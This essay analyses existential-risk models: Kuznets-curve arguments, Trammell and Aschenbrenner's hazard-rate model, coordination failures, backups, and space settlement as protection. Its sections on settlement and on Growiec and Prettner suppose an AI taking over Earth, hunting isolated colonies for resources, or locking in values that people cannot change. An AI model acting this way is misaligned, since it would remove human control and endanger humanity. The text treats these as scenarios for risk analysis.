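The name comes from the economist Simon Kuznets, who suggested in the 1950s that inequality rises and then falls as a country develops. Others later proposed the same pattern for pollution. In 1995, Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger compared air and water quality in countries with different incomes. They found that most kinds of pollution rose with income at first and then began to fall, usually before income reached about $8,000 a person in 1985 dollars. One possible explanation, from Nancy Stokey's 1998 model, is that a poor society uses the dirtiest production methods because it needs all the output it can get, and switches to cleaner ones once it is rich enough.

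The pattern fits local pollutants such as sulphur dioxide much better than it fits carbon dioxide. Sulphur dioxide harms people near its source, so a country that cleans up gets most of the benefit. Carbon dioxide harms everyone, including people not yet born. Many rich countries now emit less of it than they once did, but global emissions were still rising in 2025. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad says it is widely accepted that the curve will not turn down soon enough to prevent irresponsible levels of environmental harm, though it may prevent the 10 to 20°C of warming that could threaten human survival.

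Existential risk is more like carbon dioxide than local air pollution, because a country that makes its AI or its laboratories safer protects the whole world but pays the full cost itself. So rich countries' success in cleaning up their own air is weak evidence that they will deal with existential risk.

### Aschenbrenner's first model

The first version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper, drafted in 2019 and published in 2020, was by Aschenbrenner alone. In his model, people work either on consumption or on safety, and in both sectors some of them make goods while others do research. The hazard rate is

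δ = δ̄ × C^ε × H^(−β),

where C is total consumption, H is total safety output and δ̄ is a constant. A higher ε makes consumption more dangerous, and a higher β makes safety work more effective.

If both sectors double in size, the hazard rate is multiplied by 2^(ε − β). With Aschenbrenner's illustrative values of 0.4 for ε and 0.3 for β, it rises by about 7%. A society that kept devoting the same share of its effort to safety would therefore become increasingly dangerous as it grew. Aschenbrenner suspected that ε is larger than β. Output and technological risk both seem to have grown manyfold over the past century, even though people went from spending almost nothing on existential safety to spending something. But he had no good data on safety spending.

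Such a society can still survive if it keeps moving people from producing consumption goods to working on safety. In the model, even an impatient society chooses to do this if extra consumption loses value quickly enough as people consume more. Aschenbrenner's simulation starts from a hazard rate of about 0.1% a year today, and the rate continues to rise for some time before falling towards zero.

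But if ε is too far above β, the hazard rate keeps growing even if almost everyone works on safety. The cutoff depends on how productive research is. At the low end of the productivity range that Aschenbrenner cites, an ε of 0.5 and a β of 0.3 would make catastrophe certain. He called this case "surprisingly possible" and then set it aside, partly because nothing anyone did would change the outcome. That makes sense for deciding how to act, but an assessment of whether humanity is on course for safety has to include this case, because it is one way humanity could fail to be.

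### The newer model, step by step

Trammell and Aschenbrenner later replaced the two sectors with a single choice. Let A be the level of technology, measured by the most that people could consume if they ignored safety. It grows at a steady rate g. A planner chooses the fraction x that people actually consume, so consumption is C = Ax. The rest goes on safety, either directly, as with systems for detecting pandemics, or through bans on profitable but risky technologies. The hazard rate is now

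δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1.

In the simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people consume everything it allows, the hazard rate doubles. If they keep consumption at its old level instead, x falls by half and the hazard rate is multiplied by 2 × ¼, or ½. The condition β > α ensures that people can always make themselves safer by spending the gains from new technology on safety. Without this condition, they could avoid eventual catastrophe only by letting consumption fall to zero.

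The planner wants to maximise people's total wellbeing, discounted by 2% a year. How much wellbeing an extra dollar adds depends on γ, the rate at which extra consumption loses value. When γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of their next dollar. When γ is 1.5, doubling it cuts that value by almost two-thirds, and wellbeing has a fixed upper limit however rich people become.

Now consider giving up another 1% of consumption. The cost in wellbeing is proportional to C^(1−γ). The sacrifice lowers the hazard rate by about β%, and the benefit is proportional to βδv, where v is the value of the future. The planner buys no safety while the cost is greater than the benefit. Once safety spending begins, the planner keeps the two equal:

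C^(1−γ) = βδv.

At first people are poor and the hazard rate is low, so extra consumption matters a lot and safety spending would remove little risk. In the simulation this is still true today. Giving up 1% of consumption for safety would reduce wellbeing by a little more than twice what the extra safety is worth. The planner therefore spends nothing on safety (x = 1), and the hazard rate rises by 2% a year along with technology. Safety spending begins about 25 years from now, when the loss and the benefit become equal.

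Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that it is unappealing for the planner to spend nothing until then. People already spend something, and Ord estimated that about $100 million a year went specifically towards reducing existential risk in 2020. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that small changes to the hazard formula would let safety spending start while risk was still rising, without affecting the long-run results.

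### Why γ has to be above 1

Rearranging the planner's condition gives the hazard rate once safety spending has begun:

δ = C^(1−γ) / (βv).

If γ is above 1, the top of this fraction shrinks exponentially as consumption grows. The bottom levels off because wellbeing, and therefore the value of the future, has a ceiling. The hazard rate therefore falls exponentially, so the cumulative hazard is finite and humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely.

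If γ is 1, the numerator stays constant while the value of the future grows in proportion to time. The hazard rate then falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow to leave any chance of surviving forever. With the simulation's other settings, the hazard rate approaches 1/t itself, with t in years, so the chance of surviving from year 1,000 to year 10,000 would be about 10%.

If γ is below 1, the top and bottom of the fraction grow at the same rate, so the hazard rate settles at a constant. With γ = 0.5 and the simulation's other settings, that constant is 0.5% a year. People in this world are rich and devote an ever-larger share of output to safety, but they value extra consumption so much that they never spend enough on safety to keep the risk falling.

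Studies of financial markets and of how much people choose to work mostly estimate that γ is above 1, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5 as a central estimate. But those studies observe people at existing incomes, and the result depends on how people would value consumption hundreds of times higher. If γ is only slightly above 1, the hazard rate falls extremely slowly.

### The simulated future

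The speed of the eventual fall follows from the same equations. Once the value of the future has levelled off, the consumed fraction x changes each year by

−(α + γ − 1)/(β + γ − 1) × g = −(1.5/2.5) × 2% = −1.2%.

Technology pushes the hazard rate up by αg, or 2% a year. The falling x pushes it down by β × 1.2%, or 2.4% a year. The hazard rate therefore falls by 0.4% a year, halving roughly every 173 years. If γ were 1.1 instead of 1.5, each halving would take about 730 years.

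The table uses the simulation's formulas and settings from the December 2024 version of the paper and applies them to future years. The last column shows the results if technology stopped advancing today. The figures are approximate.

| Years from now | Yearly risk with growth | Potential consumption given up for safety | Chance of surviving so far with growth | Chance of surviving so far if technology stops |
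|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 25 | 0.18% | 0% | 96.6% | 97.3% |
| 125 | 0.11% | 71% | 84% | 87% |
| 225 | 0.07% | 92% | 77% | 78% |
| 275 | 0.06% | 95% | 75% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 0.003% | more than 99.9% | 66% | 34% |

Trammell and Aschenbrenner put the chance of surviving forever at about 65%. So even if their model is right and its planner behaves perfectly, humanity has about a one-in-three chance of destroying itself. This total risk is bounded, so in that sense such a world meets the declining-hazard standard, but the risk is several times Ord's 10% budget.

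The safe-state standard gives odd results here. With a threshold of 0.15% a year, the danger would count as over today, but the yearly risk will rise above that threshold within twenty years. The risk will be as low as today's again in 125 years, but by then it will have been falling for a century.

The model also assumes very high safety spending. After 225 years, people give up more than 90% of what they could consume to reduce risk, though growth still leaves them with several times as much as we have now. No peacetime society has made sacrifices close to this large to prevent a disaster it has never experienced. The model's optimistic result depends on people continuing to make them for centuries.

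### Stagnation and acceleration

The paper's best-known claim is that stopping technological progress makes catastrophe certain. Aschenbrenner put this as "it is stagnation that is risky" in *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)*. If technology stays at today's level, the planner's situation and the hazard rate never change, so catastrophe comes eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might be much lower than it is now, but people would live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and if this happened often enough, one of these repeats would presumably end in catastrophe.

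With the simulation's settings, that conclusion takes about 270 years to apply, as the table shows. Until then, a world that stops advancing today is safer than a growing one. A participant in the EA Forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* similarly noted that, in the 2020 model, faster growth seemed to raise risk over the first hundred years. The participant added that the model's curves run for centuries, whereas people usually discuss AI risk over decades. The result also describes permanent stagnation rather than a pause of twenty years.

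The argument for acceleration is that it shortens the time people spend at each dangerous level of technology. If the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology and on safety policy, getting through a stretch of development twice as fast halves its cumulative hazard. Acceleration also makes the future more valuable, which gives the planner a reason to spend more on safety beforehand.

In the simulation, a sudden ten-year leap in technology today would skip ten years with a yearly risk of 0.1% to 0.12%, raising the chance of long-run survival from roughly 65% to 65.7%. If AI instead permanently raised growth from 2% to 20% a year, humanity would pass through every level of technology ten times as fast, and total future risk would drop from about 35% to 4% or less.

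That last figure is questionable because it depends on the assumptions that building the technology ten times as fast adds no danger of its own and that safety policy keeps up without delay. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which policy doesn't keep up. Suppose safety measures improve on a fixed timetable, multiplying the hazard rate by 1/(1 + t)², while technology raises it in proportion to A. If A grows like the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative hazard is finite. If A grows like (1 + t) to the power 1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite and catastrophe is certain. AI could fit this example if alignment research needs a certain number of years however rich the world becomes.

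The result also concerns the speed of technology as a whole, so it doesn't tell us whether to speed up AI while everything else stays the same. According to the paper, speeding up vaccines while discouraging technologies for engineering pathogens may well be safer than speeding up or slowing down all research.

### When building the technology is the danger

For a transition risk, where the danger comes from making a change, speed matters in a different way. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add the yearly increase in technology, written Ȧ, to the hazard formula:

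δ = δ̄ × A^α × Ȧ^ζ × x^β.

The exponent ζ measures how sharply yearly risk rises with the speed of progress. Policy aside, doubling the speed halves the time it takes to reach a given level and multiplies the yearly risk along the way by 2^ζ. If ζ is 1, these effects cancel and the cumulative hazard stays the same. For example, two experiments that each carry a 1% risk are equally dangerous whether they are run together or one after the other, and only cancelling one would help. This is how risk works in the economist Charles Jones's "Russian roulette" model. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the cumulative hazard.

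Safety spending can change this, because faster and therefore riskier progress gives the planner a reason to spend more. Once spending begins, a brief acceleration lowers risk if ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the simulation's values. Before then, the cutoff is only 1. The simulated planner starts spending 25 years from now, so the cutoff today is 1.

The paper also cautions that its formula exaggerates the benefit of doing risky things at the same time. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases protects against every biological experiment under way, so its cost doesn't rise with their number, but each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Alignment work probably includes both kinds of protection, since a general method could protect many AI systems while each new model still needs its own testing.

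In the 2024 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner asked whether acceleration raises or lowers risk and concluded that it typically lowers it. In the abstract of the December 2025 version, they instead ask which growth rate minimises risk, and answer that it is "typically positive and may easily be high". According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, the safest growth rate may be finite if transition risk rises more than proportionally with the pace of experimentation, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

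2PM's conclusion that slowing down in the face of danger is "structurally misguided" doesn't follow, because a positive growth rate can still be very slow. Suppose the state risk is 0.01% a year, the transition risk from AI is 1% a year at today's pace, and doubling the pace quadruples the transition risk. Total risk on the way to a safe level of technology is lowest when the two yearly risks are equal, which happens at a tenth of today's pace. Reaching that level would take ten times as long, but the yearly risk would fall from 1.01% to 0.02%, so the cumulative hazard would be about a fifth as large. If the state risk were 1% a year instead, today's pace would be the safest.

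Whether to slow AI down therefore depends on how the danger of building advanced AI compares with the danger of waiting. Ord estimates that AI accounts for well over half of this century's existential risk. If most of that is transition risk that rises steeply with speed, the new version of the model supports slowing down.

### Whether technology or consumption is to blame

Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but has several objections to Aschenbrenner's original version. In that model, consumption drives risk. This makes sense for climate change, where people burn fuel to consume. But people who think existential risk is high mostly worry about AI and engineered pandemics, which become more dangerous as technology advances, even if consumption doesn't grow. Thorstad doubts that technology can just replace consumption in the model, because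 technology is an input to both sectors. A discovery can make both safety work and dangerous work more productive.

One reply, in *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3* (from a series of blog posts about the 2020 paper), is that ideas do no damage until somebody implements them. A society could know how to build a dangerous system and choose not to. This argument is stronger for a nuclear reactor than for an AI model, which anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run.

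Trammell and Aschenbrenner say in a footnote that their newer model is robust to Thorstad's criticism. This is true of the point about consumption, since the model's hazard rate rises directly with technology and would keep rising if policy never changed. But part of the disagreement now concerns the condition β > α, which guarantees that people can always lower risk without consuming less than before. They assume this condition because speeding or slowing growth couldn't change the outcome otherwise. That is a reason to study the case where the condition holds, but it isn't evidence that the condition holds in the real world.

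Thorstad's second objection, that some safety technologies are themselves dangerous, bears on this condition. Protecting the Earth from large asteroids would require technology to deflect them, but the same technology could direct an asteroid towards the Earth. Ord thinks the second danger is greater and that developing the technology now would be a bad idea. More workers and money would not remove the asteroid risk with current technology, and research into better technology might increase it. If much AI safety work were like this, for example because methods for understanding models also made it easier to build more capable ones, β could be lower than assumed.

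Asteroids are a very small part of total risk, so this example alone only slightly weakens the model. The problem would matter more if it also affected AI or biotechnology, but nobody has measured α or β for either.

### Who would pay for the safety

The model's planner acts for everyone, whereas real safety spending comes from separate governments and companies. Safety from extinction is a global public good, meaning that everyone benefits whether or not they helped pay for it. Thorstad points out that countries tend to provide too little of such goods because each would rather let others pay. Short election cycles and ordinary cognitive biases make the problem worse. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that their results could weaken or even reverse if policy is bad enough. They cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments spend far too little on these risks even by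 conventional standards.

We can use their equations to see how much this might matter. Suppose the world consists of twenty equal countries, and each counts only the benefits to its own people. If one country gives up 1% of its consumption, the world's hazard rate falls by 0.1%, compared with 2% if all twenty do so. Each country therefore waits much longer before it starts giving up consumption to reduce risk. With the simulation's other settings unchanged, the hazard rate peaks about 135 years from now at roughly 1.6% a year, compared with 0.18% under the single planner.

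The rate still falls after that, eventually by 0.4% a year, and the cumulative hazard remains finite. But the chance of long-run survival drops from 65% to about 2%. The Kuznets curve has the same shape in both worlds, so we could not tell which one we were in from evidence that countries spend more on safety as they get richer.

Rivalry could be more damaging than free-riding. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter named Carl argued that fear of being conquered can drive countries to spend on war and dangerous technology however rich they are. He thought that people who had solved that problem and understood the risks well could clearly combine high consumption with very low existential risk, but that otherwise greater wealth would not be the key to safety. Another reader agreed, and thought others were treating a simple model as much stronger evidence than it was.

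The same applies to AI developers. A company that slows down to make its models safer loses more than some revenue if a rival then builds the most powerful system first. Greater wealth doesn't make losing that race less damaging, and it gives every competitor more money to race with. According to Faster, please!'s *AI acceleration*, Aschenbrenner himself later argued in *Situational Awareness* that international competition could create extreme risks by pushing countries to race through a period of very rapid AI progress.

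### How much risk AI growth is worth

A planner who values extra consumption in the way the Kuznets curve requires would also be cautious about AI. If γ is above 1, wellbeing has an upper limit, however much wealth grows. Jones's 2024 paper *The A.I. Dilemma* explores the resulting trade-off between wealth and extinction risk. According to a summary in Faster, please!, even infinite wealth might not justify a risk of extinction.

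Suppose people value a year of life at four years' worth of consumption, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation. They can keep today's standard of living or take a gamble that ends in either extinction or unlimited consumption. If γ is 1.5, they should refuse the gamble whenever the chance of extinction is above one in three. The limit is one in five if γ is 2, and one in nine if γ is 3. These limits are far higher than most people would tolerate, but they assume the reward is unlimited consumption. Ordinary economic growth would justify much less risk. For example, with γ at 1.5, doubling consumption would justify at most about a 13% chance of extinction.

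Jones makes an exception for AI that helps people live longer. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does, so they can offset a risk of death much more directly. If AI doubled people's remaining years without making them richer, a purely self-interested person could accept up to a 50% chance of dying. Very high risks are acceptable in Bostrom's timing paper for the same reason. Both calculations leave out future generations.

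In *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk*, Jones considers how much people should pay for safety. US government agencies commonly value an average American's life at $10 million or more. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the country in effect spent about 4% of GDP on reducing deaths. His earlier paper with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow estimated that society would have been willing to pay 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic entirely, assuming the disease killed 0.44% of people.

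These figures show what safety would be worth if money could buy it. They don't measure how much risk each dollar would remove, and the right level of spending is much lower if the available methods don't work. The pandemic killed people every day while governments were deciding what to do, but an existential risk from AI might give no such warning. Voters might therefore never demand as much spending as the value they place on life implies.

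Growiec and Prettner reach similar conclusions from a wider range of scenarios. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, they find that a person weighing the benefits of transformative AI against the risk of extinction would devote substantial resources to safety, and in some cases would prefer not to develop the technology. In the abstract of their April 2026 revision, they add that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies substantial investment in safety and alignment.

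In their other 2025 paper, *The Paradox of Doom*, expecting extinction weakens the motive to prevent it, which could also stop the curve from turning down. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, raising the hazard rate from 0.1% to 2% a year nearly halves the value of the future if wellbeing stays constant. But safety spending in that model reduces risk by a percentage, and the same percentage cut removes twenty times as much risk at 2% as at 0.1%. The planner would therefore be willing to spend about ten times as much for the same proportional cut. The paradox is a greater problem if each dollar removes a fixed amount of risk, because the benefit of spending it then falls as the danger grows.

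*The Economics of p(doom)* also uses Aschenbrenner's hazard formula, and gives two reasons why AI risk might not fall as the Kuznets curve implies. People may fail to coordinate on safety, as in the twenty-country example, or AI systems may become locked into values that people can no longer change. Risk follows the Kuznets curve only if whoever controls society's resources wants human safety more as those resources grow. If AI systems with other aims controlled the resources, further growth would give people no more power to make themselves safe.

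For AI policy today, the long-run path of risk may matter less than what happens before risk starts to fall. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) takes Jones's and Aschenbrenner's work as evidence that societies increasingly put safety ahead of growth as they get richer, and concludes that safety deserves more weight than faster growth, other things equal. It adds that if transformative AI could arrive soon, even several years of developing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones could be quite valuable. Several years is very short if the hazard rate takes 173 years to halve, but it could be most of the time available to prepare for a dangerous AI transition.

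## Whether backups and space settlement make risk fall

Greater wealth lowers existential risk only if people choose to spend it on safety. Backups could lower risk without making any one place safer. A library with a single copy of a manuscript will eventually lose it to fire or damp. If the library keeps copies in several cities and replaces each one it loses, the text disappears only if all the copies are destroyed at about the same time. Some people hope settlements on other planets could protect humanity in the same way.

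### Copies that fail independently

Let μ be the chance that a copy fails in a given period, and N the number of copies. If the copies fail independently, the chance that all fail in the same period is μ^N. When μ is 10%, this is 1% for two copies and 0.1% for three. As long as one copy survives, the owner can use it to replace the others before the next period.

A fixed number of copies only postpones the loss. In this example, three copies have a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 periods but only a 0.005% chance of lasting 10,000. The number of copies therefore has to keep growing, though Sandberg and Armstrong proved that it can grow as slowly as the logarithm of time. Suppose the owner adds a copy each time the age of the collection grows by a factor of a, so that N = logₐ(t). The risk in period t is then

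μ^N = 1/t^k, where k = ln(1/μ) / ln(a).

Risks of this form have a finite sum only if k is greater than 1, so a has to be less than 1/μ.

When μ is 10%, a has to be less than 10. An owner who starts with one copy and adds another each time the collection's age doubles meets this condition. Each stage lasts twice as long as the previous one but has a tenth of the risk per period, so it adds about a fifth as much to the cumulative hazard. The collection has about an 88% chance of surviving forever, and after a million periods it contains only 20 copies. If the owner instead waits for the age to grow tenfold before adding each copy, every stage adds about 0.9 to the cumulative hazard. The collection then has about a 0.4% chance of lasting a million periods and is certain to be lost eventually.

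A backup can also make up for risk that falls too slowly. If the risk to each of two independent copies falls in proportion to 1/t, the risk of losing both falls in proportion to 1/t², which is fast enough.

There would be enough room for this for a very long time. Sandberg and Armstrong point out that the speed of light prevents the number of copies from growing faster than the cube of time, but that is still far faster than logarithmic growth. Eventually the expansion of the universe would put new material out of reach, and matter might become too unstable to store information.

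### Dangers that strike every copy

The calculation holds only if the copies fail independently. A *common-mode risk* is a danger that strikes all backups, settlements or safeguards at once. The table adds a 0.1% common-mode risk per period to copies that each have a 10% chance of failing independently.

| Copies | Risk of total loss per period, independent failures only | With the common-mode risk | Chance of lasting 1,000 periods, independent failures only | With the common-mode risk |
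|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 1.1% | 0.004% | 0.002% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 37% | 14% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.11% | 90% | 33% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.1% | over 99.99% | 37% |

The first few copies greatly reduce the risk, but after about the fourth, nearly all the remaining risk is common-mode, meaning that a single event could destroy every copy. Eubanks gives the example of a giant comet hitting the planet. If the yearly chance of such an event stays constant, all the copies will eventually be lost, however many there are. Backups could therefore bring the hazard rate low enough for a safe-state standard, but they could meet the declining-hazard standard only if the common-mode risk also kept falling.

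Sandberg and Armstrong expect that common-mode risks, which threaten all copies at once, will dominate in practice. Some would come from the backup system itself, for example if it failed to detect a lost copy or replaced it with a faulty one. To reduce these risks, they suggest managing the copies with several independent systems and slowly adding more. Extra systems would not reduce external dangers, and once those dominate, they see "no further advantage in expanding the scheme".

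Partial dependence is less serious. If a fraction r of M copies always fail together, those copies count as one, and the risk of total loss is μ^(1 + (1 − r)M). For example, if eight of ten settlements would fail together, the ten are as safe as three independent ones. People could make up for this by building more settlements.

### Being many or being smart

Eubanks distinguishes two ways to survive indefinitely. A population can make many varied copies of itself, as living species do. A single subject, such as a civilisation, has to keep getting better at predicting and avoiding danger.

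Copying can work even when each copy is fragile. If every copy has a 50% chance of failing each year and the owner adds just one copy a year, the chance of surviving forever is about 29%.

Eubanks illustrates the difference with a game. On each turn the environment may be helpful, neutral or deadly, and a player decides whether to take part before finding out which. Suppose taking part has always been safe on odd-numbered turns, but turn 999 is deadly. A single player who has learned that odd-numbered turns are safe dies on that turn. In a varied population, some players happen to sit out that turn, and they repopulate afterwards. A thousand identical players would all die, so having more players doesn't help here unless they differ.

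A single player has to discover the exception in advance. If it can change its rules, it also has to predict its own future behaviour. Eubanks links this to the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Similarly, no general method can determine, for every self-modifying system, whether it will eventually destroy itself. People might still be able to prove that a particular system is safe, and Eubanks recommends research on such proofs.

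### The case for settling space

All humans live on one planet, so a large enough disaster could kill everyone. Sagan concluded that "every surviving civilization is obliged to become spacefaring". The astronomer Milan Ćirković agrees, arguing in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019) that a single biosphere is always more fragile than several. He puts the traditional estimate of the risk from a large asteroid at about 1 in 100 million a year. If humanity faced no other danger, it would last 100 million years on average at that rate, so asteroids are a good reason to settle space eventually, but not urgently.

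In *We the Living*, Ćirković (2026) says that people should ask whether a refuge works before asking whom it would save. A Mars settlement that needed spare parts from Earth would not outlive Earth for long. A commenter on *Space settlement and the time of perils* pointed out that such a settlement could still be useful if its people could wait out a temporary disaster, such as a nuclear winter or a pandemic, and then return.

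Thorstad's main objection in *High risk, low reward* is that settlement would mostly protect people from dangers that make up little of the total risk. Asteroids and supervolcanoes are very unlikely to devastate two planets in quick succession, but Ord puts all natural risk over the next century at 1 in 10,000, compared with one in six for existential risk as a whole. Removing all natural risk would leave more than 99.9% of the total. Natural risk and climate change, which Ord puts at 1 in 1,000, together make up less than 1% of the total.

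Thorstad doubts that an AI able to control all life on Earth would struggle to control a few Martian colonists. He also doubts that people who released a pathogen deadly enough to kill everyone on Earth would be unable to get it to Mars. He accepts that settlements around distant stars might have years to prepare for a threat, since nothing can travel faster than light, but he expects it to take many millennia to gain this protection. If existential risk stayed at 20% per century, humanity would have only about a 1 in 70,000 chance of surviving the fifty centuries until then.

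### Whether some settlements could escape

Ord also doubts that settlement would be enough, because war, disease and tyranny can spread between planets and unaligned AI would probably reach them all. Rendall (2024) replies in *Space settlement and the time of perils* that an AI transmitted as data needs someone to receive it. Some groups would settle new worlds to isolate themselves, for religious or moral reasons or because they feared unaligned AI. They might refuse all contact, perhaps with the help of their own superintelligence. Others might give up modern technology. Humanity would still have a long future if only a few settlements survived.

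A commenter objected that a hostile AI wouldn't need a receiver, because sending an automated probe to kill colonists is much easier than sending the colonists themselves. Rendall thought an AI would need strange motives to hunt down people living in isolation, and that defenders would have an advantage if they could see the probe coming. The commenter answered that an AI that wanted every available resource would have the same reason to attack a colony on Pluto as an isolated tribe on Earth. Spacecraft can already reach Pluto in about ten years.

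The disagreement is largely about whether the settlements' fates would be independent. Suppose an AI has taken over Earth and each of ten settlements has a 10% chance of escaping it. If their chances are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one escapes. If the AI either catches all of them or leaves them all alone, that chance is only 10%, and building a hundred more settlements would not raise it. Rendall's argument works well for an AI that spreads by deception or has no interest in remote places, but much less well for one that expands to gather resources.

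Isolation also makes it harder for settlements to replace one another, as the backup theorem requires. If ten settlements each had a 1% chance of failing per century and failed sites were never resettled, the chance that any settlement would survive 1,000 centuries would be only about 0.04%. If the survivors could resettle failed sites each century, all ten would have to fail in the same century, and the chance of that is 1 in 10²⁰ per century. But the ships that brought new settlers could also bring a pathogen or a dangerous AI.

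### Whether settlement adds danger

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that settling space would make extinction more likely. In an interview, *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future*, Deudney (2016) described a "solar archipelago" in which Earth would be at a disadvantage and humans would split into several intelligent species with very advanced technology. Milligan (2024) writes in *Is Space Expansion the Road to Dystopia?* that Deudney's main worries include a war between Earth and a Mars colony, a drift towards an authoritarian world state, and the use of asteroids as weapons.

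Asteroid deflection is the clearest example of a safeguard that can create a common-mode risk. In Open Forum's *Planet wars*, Deudney shares Ord's worry that people could use deflection technology to aim an asteroid at Earth. He cites a 1964 proposal for a deterrent that would use an asteroid 2 to 8 kilometres wide, whose impact would release several million megatons of energy. Milligan replies that the technology would also help people deflect such an attack, so the danger might be temporary, like the worst years of the Cold War.

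In *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space*, published in Nautilus, Émile Torres draws on Deudney's work and similarly concludes that the chance of annihilation could rise in a colonised universe. In a 2019 paper replying to Torres, Ćirković argues that war between stars would make little sense, because attackers would face enormous delays and could find undefended resources elsewhere. However, this does not answer Deudney's worry about the solar system, where Ćirković himself calls communication delays of minutes or hours trivial. People would have to live through a period in which settlements were close enough to fight one another before any were far enough away to be safe.

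More settlements would also mean more places where somebody could build something that threatened them all. In *Summary of and thoughts on "Dark Skies" by Daniel Deudney*, Fenwick (2022) reports that Deudney thinks settlement would worsen AI risk because people on Earth could not stop distant colonies from building unfriendly AI. Suppose each settlement has a 10% chance per century of failing independently of the others and a 0.01% chance of creating something that destroys every settlement. The risk of losing every settlement in a century falls from about 10% with one settlement to 0.05% with four, then rises to 0.2% with twenty. If these chances stayed constant, adding settlements forever would eventually make catastrophe certain.

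Neither side has measured these chances, and Deudney's claim that extinction is likely goes further than his examples support. Fenwick notes that a conflict might leave a victor alive. The astronomer Ian Crawford, replying to Deudney in *Brightening the Skies* (2022), attributes the danger to the lack of government between societies, a condition that already exists on Earth. He thinks stronger international institutions could reduce the danger both on Earth and in space.

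Deudney's practical advice, to hold off on settling space for at least several centuries, is easier to defend. On Ord's figures, three more centuries of exposure to natural hazards would add about 0.03 percentage points of risk. If settlement in that time protected people only from natural hazards, even a 0.1% chance that it caused a fatal war would outweigh the benefit. The case for going sooner therefore depends on whether early settlements could also protect people from human-made dangers.

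### Where copies would help with AI

Backups and space settlement could help with some AI dangers. If AI-assisted attacks on power grids and food supplies caused civilisation to collapse on Earth, a self-sufficient settlement could preserve the knowledge needed to rebuild. It might also survive an engineered pathogen if it closed its ports in time. Refuges on Earth would offer some of the same protection and could be ready much sooner. Ćirković mentions proposals for such refuges, as well as for food stockpiles and banks of data and DNA.

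Distance protects settlements less from ideas than from invasion. Ćirković expects harmful political or religious movements to spread between worlds more easily by signal than by conquest, although he also expects people to get much better at resisting them. A lock-in of bad values could therefore spread even to settlements too distant to conquer.

A takeover by an AI that seeks resources everywhere is the clearest example of a danger shared by every settlement. A hidden flaw in a widely used model could be another. If every settlement used the same model to run its farms and air supply, they could all fail in the same way, like Eubanks's identical players on turn 999. Using different models would make a shared failure less likely, but building more models advanced enough to threaten other settlements would also create more chances of building one that did.

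## Whether institutions or advanced AI can keep risk low permanently

Wealth and backups do little against a danger that would strike everywhere at once, so somebody has to keep preventing it for as long as it remains possible. The most ambitious hope is for an arrangement that maintains itself once people have set it up. Some writers expect humanity to become wise enough to sustain one, while others expect advanced AI to do most of the maintenance.

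### Growing wiser

Sagan thought humanity was in danger because its power had grown faster than its wisdom, and Ord agrees. Ord treats humanity as a single agent in its infancy. He hopes it will grow up by acquiring virtues such as prudence, patience and unity, which a civilisation could have even if its members became no more virtuous. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that an optimist could expect humanity's "sanity level" to rise this century as prejudices recede and people get used to thinking about global risks.

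In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad objects that neither Sagan nor Ord explains why wisdom should grow so much, or how it would reduce risk quickly. He accepts that people may come to take existential risk more seriously, but considers such trends far too weak to end the time of perils. One of his examples is the merging of all countries into one. He estimates that the larger nations each contain at least 5% of the world's population, so a merger would multiply the number of people each of their governments looks after by at most twenty. (The United States has only about 4%, so its factor would be about 24.) Leaders could then value safety up to twenty times as much, which Thorstad says is still orders of magnitude less than what is needed.

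But his factor of twenty measures how much more a united world would care about safety, and risk might not fall by the same factor. In the twenty-country calculation based on Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, replacing the separate governments with a single planner raised the chance of long-run survival from about 2% to 65%. Growing wealth was lowering risk in both cases. Unity may therefore be unable to end the danger alone, but still greatly improve the chance of survival when something else is also lowering risk.

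Patience could in principle do much more to keep risk low. At a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, a planner who discounts the future by 2% a year values humanity's survival at about 48 years of human life, while one who doesn't discount values it at 1,000 years. At a rate of one in a million a year, the figures would be about 50 years and a million years. Citizens' assemblies and commissioners for future generations have made some governments a little more patient, but Thorstad doubts that a mostly impatient public would make great sacrifices for people in the far future. He expects voters to reject any government much more patient than they are.

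Virtues can also lapse. Suppose civilisation is prudent 99% of the time and faces no risk while it is, but the hazard rate returns to 0.1% a year during the other 1%. The average rate is then 1 in 100,000 a year, and cumulative risk would reach a 1% limit in about a thousand years. The average rate would fall further only if the lapses became rarer, shorter or less dangerous.

### A vulnerable world

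Even a short lapse could be fatal if someone had already invented a sufficiently destructive technology. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without knowing their colour. A black ball is a technology that by default devastates the civilisation that discovers it. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, people will eventually draw a black ball, and devastation will then be extremely likely unless the world has left its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop every dangerous individual, no authority can reliably stop dangerous states, and people have a wide range of motives.

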